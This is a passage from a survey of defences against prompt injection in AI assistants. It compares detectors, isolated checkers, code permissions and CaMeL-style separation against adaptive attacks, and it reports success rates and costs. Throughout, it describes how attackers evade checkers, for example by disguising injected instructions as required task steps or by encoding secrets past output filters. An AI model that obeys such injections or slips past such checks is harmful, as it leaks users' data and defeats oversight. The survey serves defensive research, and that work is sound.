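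The researchers attacked DataSentinel with reinforcement learning on two of the original language tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The attack made the working model do one task in place of the other with over 80% accuracy, about as high as without a defence, and it evaded the detector every time. The successful text redefined the user's task instead of adding a separate instruction, so there was no clear conflict for the detector to find.

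The attacker model did poorly at first, but partway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, and then it improved rapidly. Its score included how likely the detector was to repeat the secret key, which is more information than the detector's verdict alone. Liu and colleagues' own strongest attack had full access to both models but mostly failed (section 3). So access alone doesn't make an attack strong, and a defence may fail against a new adaptive attack even if it has withstood an earlier one.

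The paper also states that the attacks still worked against combinations of filters. It doesn't name the combinations or give success rates, so readers can't tell how much harder the attacks became. In one scenario of the LLMail-Inject contest, combining the defences roughly halved the share of teams that succeeded, compared with the language-model judge alone (section 4).

People were at least as effective as the programs. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%, though it was run only once and there were hundreds of contestants. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

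The working models in this study are more than a year old. Newer ones are harder to hijack, but adaptive attacks still work on them. In the BrowseSafe++ experiment described in section 5, a program that could try 64 versions of each injection hijacked Claude Sonnet 5 on about 31% of tasks when no separate checker was used.

Despite their results, the researchers still consider filters a useful but limited layer of defense, because filters are easy to add and stop some simple attacks.

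### Defences that passed their own adaptive tests

Some developers of checkers have reported much better results from adaptive tests. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which uses a general model to find and remove injections. They attacked agents protected by PromptArmor with AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates and improves them according to how often they succeed. They then selected the five best templates and counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of the five worked. The success rate was 0.34%, compared with 37% for the same templates without PromptArmor.

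*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach with a smaller, specially trained model. DataFilter, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads the user's request together with the outside text and copies out the text, omitting any injected instructions. The researchers built its training set from about 19,000 ordinary examples and copies of them with simulated injections.

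DataFilter's developers also wrote adaptive attacks by hand that addressed the filter directly, for example by telling it to stay inactive or to treat the injected instruction as clean data. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 16% of the time on AgentDojo and more than 70% on a set of general tasks. With DataFilter, they succeeded at most 1% of the time. A trained filter can therefore resist explicit attempts to steer it, at least in the forms its developers thought of.

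Wang and colleagues then reported results for both defences under the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which one of that paper's authors supplied:

| Defence | Success in the developers' own adaptive test | Success of the search attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| PromptArmor | 0.34% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 0% to 1% | 83% |
| None | – | 100% |

The number of attempts probably explains much of this large difference. Shi and colleagues allowed five general templates per scenario, while the search could generate hundreds of texts for each scenario and use every failure to guide later attempts. The working models also seem to have differed. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while the search results for the older defences match those for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shi and colleagues also hadn't released their code, so the DataFilter researchers had to reconstruct PromptArmor, with a modified prompt.

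Wang and colleagues call the search an unrealistic worst case because it assumes the attacker knows the system and its defences, but they acknowledge that it breaks DataFilter. Some of the texts that got through were worded to look like a necessary step in the user's task.

This disguise is hard to counter because the filter keeps instructions that seem relevant to the user's request. An earlier version of DataFilter wasn't given the request. It reduced the success rate of all the fixed AgentDojo attacks to zero by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. Giving the filter the request allowed it to keep instructions that were relevant to the task, but also gave attackers a reason to make theirs look relevant.

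### An attacker model that trains in advance

The search attack works on one scenario at a time and may need dozens of attempts for each. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, to write injections for texts it hadn't seen before. During training, the model received only the defended system's answers and a signal for whether each attack succeeded.

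Training such an attacker is difficult when the defence is strong, because almost every attempt fails. The attacker then tends to repeat the few texts that worked instead of producing new ones. PISmith counters this by rewarding variety while successes are rare and by giving each rare success extra weight. Against a working model trained to resist injections, these changes raised the attacker's success rate per attempt from 5% with ordinary training to 87%.

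Training the attacker took 15,000 queries on 100 examples from a single question-answering dataset. The researchers then tested it on that dataset and twelve others, including summarisation, with ten candidate texts for each case. The attack goals resembled the one in the supplier's email, such as adding a phishing link or an advertisement to the answer. The researchers also told the attacker to present its goal as a required step in the user's task, so it didn't have to discover that disguise.

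The working model in this comparison was another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The task score measures how well it did the user's task when there was no attack. The fixed attack combines several known tricks.

| Defence | Task score | Fixed attack | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.74 | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 25% | 89% | 96% |
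| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 52% | 63% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 49% | 71% |

PromptArmor stopped about a third of the fixed attacks but did not change PISmith's success rate. PromptGuard and PIGuard looked quite effective against the fixed attacks but stopped few of PISmith's.

DataSentinel and DataFilter did better but also reduced the task score. Some of their apparent protection could come from blocking or deleting text whether or not it contains an attack. A checker that blocked a quarter of all texts at random would reduce both the task score and the attack success rate by about a quarter. DataSentinel reduced the task score by 26% and PISmith's success rate per attempt by 43%, while DataFilter reduced them by 15% and 47%. Both therefore stopped more attacks than random blocking would for the same loss in task score, and DataFilter's loss was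 smaller.

Yin and colleagues conclude that none of these defences can both keep the system useful and resist an adaptive attacker. They tested a small working model that followed 63% of plain injections without a defence, so a stronger model might not have followed many of the texts that got past the checkers. They also tested each defence on its own, so their results don't show how PISmith would do against several at once.

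Some tests used stronger working models without a separate checker. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5-nano at most 2% of the time. PISmith succeeded on 24% of single attempts, and on 52% after training on a wider range of tasks.

Defenders can use the same technique. Yin and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red alongside the models that had to resist it, which forced the attacker to keep finding new methods. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and reported that the new model failed several times less often than the previous one on its hardest test of direct injections. This training strengthens the working model, but a developer could presumably train a checker the same way. DataSentinel's training already alternates between attack and defence (section 3), though for only three rounds.

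### Is disagreement between models expensive to prevent?

A system that compares several models might be harder to beat, because an attacker has to mislead all of them with the same text. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) argues that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to rely on properties that attackers can't easily manipulate, such as disagreement between models.

The number of texts an attacker must try depends on how much the checkers' errors overlap. Suppose each checker misses one in ten of the attacker's texts. With one checker, the attacker needs ten tries on average. With three checkers whose errors are independent, the average rises to 1,000. But if the models share a weakness and 5% of the texts get past all three, the average is only 20. An attacker who revises each text after a failure would probably need fewer tries in every case.

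Munirathinam's experiments test prompt-shield, an open-source tool, rather than the claim about disagreement between models. The tool combines 34 detectors, many of which look for fixed patterns. One detector compares the wording of a text with known attacks and allows for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 versions whose wording avoided its list of synonyms. Another looks for sudden changes in writing style and ignores texts below a minimum length. It caught all 20 long attacks and none of 20 short ones.

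The full set of detectors blocked all 20 short texts. This is weak evidence for combining detectors, because Munirathinam designed the texts to evade only the style detector. A classifier based on a small language model flagged all 20 by itself, so the other detectors added nothing. Without the classifier, the system blocked 14. An attacker who knew about the whole system would try to evade the classifier too, and most of the filters that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* were classifiers of this type.

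Munirathinam also tested the tool on 30 business documents with reworded injections that didn't target any particular detector. With the classifier switched off, the remaining detectors caught 22. The style detector caught none, because the injections matched the conversational style of the surrounding text. It could also miss a well-written hidden line in a supplier's email for the same reason.

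Attacks on committees of judges are a more direct test. In the results in section 4, an adaptive attack succeeded about half as often against seven judges as against three, though this may be because the added models were better judges.

The transfer results in section 5 suggest that the extra effort may be modest, because an attack that hijacks the most resistant model in a group often works on the others too. But those results are for working models, not checkers.

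MELON compares two runs of the same model, so its failure doesn't show whether a check that compares different models would also fail. Using different models would make it harder for an attacker to predict both responses. But an attacker could still hide an instruction that any competent assistant would mistake for part of the task, in which case the models would agree and the check would miss the attack.

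### Few attempts and little feedback

The automated attackers in these studies could try many times and learn from the results. The LLMail-Inject contest limited what contestants could learn by hiding the assistant's replies to their emails, though they knew which defences they faced.

According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 224 teams made 370,724 submissions between December 2024 and February 2025. Each combination of scenario, working model and defence was a separate level, and the two leading teams solved 36 levels each. To solve a level, an email had to reach the assistant, get past the defence and trigger the right tool call, so the contest didn't cover attacks that only change a summary.

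Hiding the replies didn't make the assistant safe. The winner, who competed alone, built up texts step by step instead of starting with long, complex ones. But most teams failed at some levels. In the scenario described in section 4, 83% of the teams that tried to beat all the defences combined never did. The contest can't show how much hiding the replies contributed to this, because no team could see them. It also provides little evidence about attackers with few attempts, since the average team made about 1,655.

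Abdelnabi and colleagues then strengthened the defences based on the failures in the first phase and ran the contest again. The changes included newer detectors and a blocklist designed to catch the successful emails and paraphrases of them, so attackers with a working email would have had to find a new one.

The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* gives a rough idea of why the number of attempts matters. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker's probability of at least one success would be:

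| Attempts | No defence | MELON |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 69% | 4% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

MELON would make a large difference against an attacker who gets ten attempts but almost none against one who gets 1,000. The same defence can look excellent in one study and useless in another, depending on how many attempts each study allows.

These percentages only illustrate the principle. Attacks on GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort succeeded 2.3% of the time without MELON and 1.1% with it, but at low effort the rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4% with MELON. In two other scenarios, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more than twice as often with a filter as without one. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the rates must partly reflect who took part and how often they resubmitted a text that had already worked. Contestants had a reason to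 resubmit because shorter attacks earned more points.

In the June 2026 challenge described in section 1, nobody extracted the secret from the assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but participants made an average of only three attempts each. The search attack needed a median of 58 attempts to hijack an undefended GPT-5 Mini, a much weaker model, so the challenge doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would have held up against a more persistent attacker.

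A limit on attempts also helps less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. The LLMail-Inject winner pointed out that a real attacker would test on their own account first, as the supplier in the running example could (section 1). After training against a system protected by PromptArmor, PISmith's attacker succeeded on 92% of its single attempts, each of which would be just one email to the victim. Most of these attempts were on datasets it hadn't trained on.

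Attackers gain less from practising on a copy of the checker if the victim's checker differs from it. Munirathinam describes a component of prompt-shield that makes a checker stricter towards senders whose texts repeatedly come close to triggering an alarm. In a test, ten texts from one sender passed with scores of 0.65, just below the threshold of 0.7. The system then lowered the threshold for that sender and blocked an eleventh text that scored 0.63. A text with the same score from another sender still passed. This would make the victim's own system harder to probe, but it wouldn't detect practice on a separate account, and an attacker could try to avoid it by changing addresses.

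## Which designs give the attacker less influence over the check, and at what cost?

Most of the checkers that failed in section 7 read the attacker's text, so an attacker could reword it until the checker let it through. Other designs keep that text away from the checker, use ordinary code for the check, or limit what the assistant can do once it has read the text. These designs give the attacker less influence, but they cover fewer kinds of harm or make the assistant slower and less useful.

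### Checkers that never read the outside text

A checker can use just the user's request and the assistant's proposed action to decide whether the action serves the request. Because the checker doesn't read the email or web page that led to the action, an attacker can't address it directly.

Google built a checker of this kind, the User Alignment Critic, for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes it as a separate Gemini model that reviews each action after the main model proposes it. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. When it rejects an action, the main model gets feedback and tries a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same design as part of Chrome's "auto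 browse" feature. Neither post gives a miss rate or a false positive rate.

The checker in Claude Code's auto mode (section 4) works similarly. Anthropic strips out tool outputs and the agent's messages, so the checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the checker also read the agent's messages, a hijacked agent could repeat the attacker's arguments to it.

*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a design that leaves this route partly open. A planner that reads only the user's instruction and the tool definitions lists the actions the task should need. PlanGuard blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the details of the call differ from the planned action, another model decides whether the difference is harmless. That model also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which the attacker's text may have influenced.

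A tool call can also carry some of the attacker's words, for example in a web address or the body of a message, but only if the attacker gets the working model to write them there.

If the line in the supplier's email told the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger, an isolated checker could easily flag the forwarding, because the user asked only for a summary. In the running example, the line only changes the summary, so the checker has no suspicious action to flag.

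The checker also has trouble when the right action depends on the email. Suppose the user asks the assistant to write to the supplier's new contact. The address has to come from the email, and the checker can't tell whether the assistant took it from the supplier's announcement or from the attacker's line.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack in their survey, with GPT-4o-mini as the working model. MELON and Progent, a system that enforces access rules on tool calls, stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool. They did little against attacks that changed a detail of the right action or corrupted the reasoning that led to it.

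An isolated checker can still be inaccurate. The one in auto mode missed 17% of real dangerous actions (section 4). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the checker may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's environment.

Even so, an isolated checker can stop many attacks. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) had a model compare every proposed action with the user's request. This reduced the success rate of a set of fixed attacks on Llama 3.3 70B from 45% to 7%, but tasks took 3.6 times as long.

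### Checks in ordinary code

An attacker can't persuade ordinary code to ignore its rules, although the rules may not cover the attack. Li, Cao and Xiao's ToolFence uses code for most of its checks. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the values it may receive or where those values may come from, and how often the agent may use the tool.

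If the user asks to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the code allows one payment of that amount to that recipient. It blocks payments to anyone else and a second payment to BillPay. When the agent needs to take a legitimate step that isn't already allowed, an isolated model can add a permission for it.

The same attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against ToolFence, which took 1.8 times as long as the agent alone. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed the checks on values, the attack success rate rose to 24%, so checking only that the agent is using the right tool isn't enough. When they instead stopped the isolated model from adding permissions, the agent completed 36% of its tasks under attack, down from 44%.

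Code can check where a value came from, but not whether it is true. If the user asks the assistant to pay the account given in the supplier's email, the permission has to accept an account number from that email, even if an attacker wrote it. In one experiment, ToolFence wrongly allowed five calls, all in a task where the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

Chrome also uses code for some of its checks. According to Parker, Chrome restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an invented address could carry private information to an attacker's site. It also asks the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those of banks.

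An email assistant could similarly refuse to write to anyone outside the user's address book. It could also flag any telephone number in a summary that isn't in the company's supplier records. In the running example, this second check would catch the attacker's number, but it would also flag the new contact's real number and fail to detect that the price rise is missing.

### A filter that leaked nothing

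The clearest apparent success for a check written in code comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), in which Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested nine configurations of a chatbot with more than 20,000 attacks. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing.

The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off, and its developer's prompt contained three secrets, including a database access code. The attacker, another copy of the same model, sent its attacks directly into the chat. It made ten attempts per round, kept the five that leaked the most and rewrote them for the next round. It also tried new strategies from a list of more than 40.

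A program scored each answer from 0 to 1. Each secret in the answer added 0.30, the chatbot's secret persona name added 0.10, and each run of at least seven consecutive words from the prompt added 0.05. A score of 0.9 therefore usually meant that all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---:|
| None | 9 |
| Pattern filter and a model that checks the input | 39 |
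| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Higher stated priority for the developer's prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the rest of the prompt | 277 |
| Code filter on the output | Never in 500 rounds |
| All of these defences together | Never in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | Never in 500 rounds |

The defence that used a second model as a checker failed first. The checker read the attacker's text, and the attacker could keep rephrasing that text until the checker let it through.

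The output filter blocked any answer that contained a piece of the developer's prompt. Deep and colleagues ran the filter alone and the full combination three times each, and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the total for each configuration.

However, the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact pieces of text from the prompt, so the filter was designed to block nearly any answer that the program would have counted as a leak. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the filter could have let the answer through and the program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both can miss such leaks. The result shows only that the filter reliably blocked exact copies of text from the prompt.

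The filter also weakened the attacker's search because every blocked attack scored zero, so the attacker couldn't tell which attempts were closest to working. A real attacker who suspected a filter would probably ask for the secret in code.

The task was also unusually well suited to a filter, because the developer knew exactly which text must never appear. A filter would also work for a password or access code that the email assistant must not reveal, but not for the missing price rise or the attacker's telephone number, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Nor would it prevent an unauthorised payment or a deleted file, since either can happen without a secret appearing in the answer. A model can't leak a secret it never receives, so Deep and colleagues still recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt where possible.

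The study's main conclusion is that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. This is true of the defences used separately, but the combination without the output filter did much better. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10. An exact copy of one secret would have scored 0.30, so none got out. This was one run, and a longer one might have broken the combination too.

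### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Another approach is to accept that the attacker may hijack the model that reads the email, and to limit what that model can do. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

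To summarise the supplier's email, the privileged model would plan to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and show the user the summary. The privileged model would refer to the summary by a label, such as "email-summary-1", without reading it. Ordinary code would then display the summary on the user's screen. The hidden line couldn't make the assistant forward the inbox, because the privileged model never reads the line and the quarantined model can't send mail.

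This pattern still lets an attacker change the details of a planned action. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. An injection in the notes could make the model return the attacker's address, and the assistant would send the document there.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this weakness. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The address that the quarantined model found in the notes therefore counts as untrusted, and a security policy can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to it.

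*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses both designs mathematically. In its example, when the system lacks CaMeL's record of where data came from, an injected email makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends to the attacker. With that record, the system refuses to send the reply. But an attacker who could see the refused request and its contents would still learn about the notes, so error messages also need careful handling.

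Separation applies the same limits to all outside text, so unlike detection, it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If a detector misses an attack, that attack can do anything the assistant can do. Separation has no miss rate in the sense of section 1, but its guarantee covers only the actions that the plan and the policies control. In the running example, the hidden line could still hijack the quarantined model, and the user would still receive the altered summary.

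The main cost is that the assistant completes fewer tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to specialised ones. They measured usefulness on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, and security on a version of AgentDojo with fixed attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
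|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 completed six fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it, which could be chance. It resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show any security benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so the results don't include the effects of approval requests or blocked actions.

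Most of the tasks failed because the privileged model has to write the plan before it knows what the outside text contains. An ordinary assistant can read an email, see that it needs an attachment, and open it. CaMeL can do this only if the original plan allowed for it, so it is poorly suited to a request such as "read the supplier's email and deal with anything urgent". In their survey, Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of 41 published defences couldn't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds.

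The few attacks that succeeded with CaMeL passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An injection in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent put into its written instruction to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the injection as part of a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

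Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the handover had turned untrusted text into an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the next agent's privileged model can't read. No attack succeeded after that, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Delay, price and human review

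CaMeL can also be slow. On 200 AgentDojo cases with the model Qwen3-max, Li, Cao and Xiao measured an average of 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. ToolFence is their own system, and a different implementation of CaMeL might be faster.

Other checks add less delay but can still double the computing required. Wang and colleagues measured four defences that act on an agent's tools or actions, relative to the same agent without a defence:

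| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| MELON | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Tool filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |

Model providers usually charge by the token, so MELON would roughly double the bill. Task Shield, which uses a model to check whether each action fits the user's task, would nearly double it. Progent seems to save time only because it often stops a task early. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when there was no attack.

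The delay also depends on the checking model. In the tests by Lan and colleagues (section 6), the small Prompt Guard 2 classifiers took about 0.045 seconds per text, while GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds. GovTech chose a single light judge for its live chatbots partly for this reason (section 4). Chrome runs its injection classifier at the same time as the main model, so the check adds less delay.

A common way to reduce the cost is to let a fast detector handle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a better reviewer. Lan and colleagues tested this with three fast detectors and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. They calculated how many inputs the reviewer would have to read for the whole system to miss at most 1% of attacks:

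| Fast detector | Inputs sent to the reviewer | Harmless inputs flagged | Mean delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 91.9% | 40.6% | 3.7 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | 92.5% | 43.7% | 3.7 seconds |
| Jev | 92.6% | 45.8% | 3.9 seconds |

The fast detectors saved almost no time, because the reviewer still had to read nearly everything. The system also flagged more than two in five harmless inputs.

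The reviewer caused many of these false alarms. To avoid missing attacks, Lan and colleagues set it to flag any text it rated more than about 5% likely to be an attack. On the data used to choose this threshold, it missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless texts. A less sensitive reviewer would have flagged fewer harmless texts, but it might have missed too many attacks to meet the 1% target.

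The test set also exaggerates how much a reviewer would have to read in practice, because 88% of its inputs were attacks, whereas most ordinary email is harmless. But the detectors handled so few inputs on their own that at least 31% to 37% of the harmless ones must have gone to the reviewer, even if every input the detectors handled was harmless. If a company received 1,000 emails a day like those harmless inputs and a person spent one minute on each escalated email, the reviews would take at least five or six hours a day.

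People also become less careful when a system asks for approval too often. Willison quotes a warning about this "user fatigue" from CaMeL's developers, who also acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the security policies. Chrome therefore asks for approval only at important steps, such as payments, messages and signing in with a saved password. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code's checker began reviewing actions by default on several plans in August 2026, and users have to approve actions only after repeated blocks.

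### When a check that can be beaten is worth running

Chrome still checks every page for injections, although Parker says the classifier "cannot flag everything". An attack that gets past it must also get past the isolated checker and the limits on which sites the agent can use. Because these layers rely on different information, text that gets past the classifier won't automatically get past the others.

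Whether a fallible check is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. On average, it pays for itself if:

b × s × r × L > (1 − b) × f × A + c

Here b is the share of inputs that contain an attack, s is the share of those attacks that would succeed without the check, and r is the share of those successes that the check prevents. L is the loss from a successful attack, f is the false positive rate, A is the cost of a false alarm, and c is the cost of running the check once.

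Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an attack, and 10% of the attacks would succeed without the check. The check stops 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded and flags 1% of harmless emails. Running it costs $0.001 per email, and each false alarm costs $0.50 of someone's time. For every 100,000 emails, the check costs about $600 in total and prevents seven successful attacks, so it pays for itself if a successful attack would cost more than about $86.

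If attackers adapted until the check prevented only 10% of those successes, the threshold would rise to about $600. A check that attackers usually beat could therefore still be worth running on an assistant that can send confidential files, but it would be harder to justify for one that only summarises newsletters. A false positive rate of 40%, like those in the deferral experiment, would raise the original threshold from $86 to nearly $2,900.

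The calculation assumes that the assistant's powers stay the same. If a developer adds a check and then lets the assistant make payments without approval, the possible loss from each missed attack rises. The user could then be worse off than with an unchecked assistant that has fewer powers.
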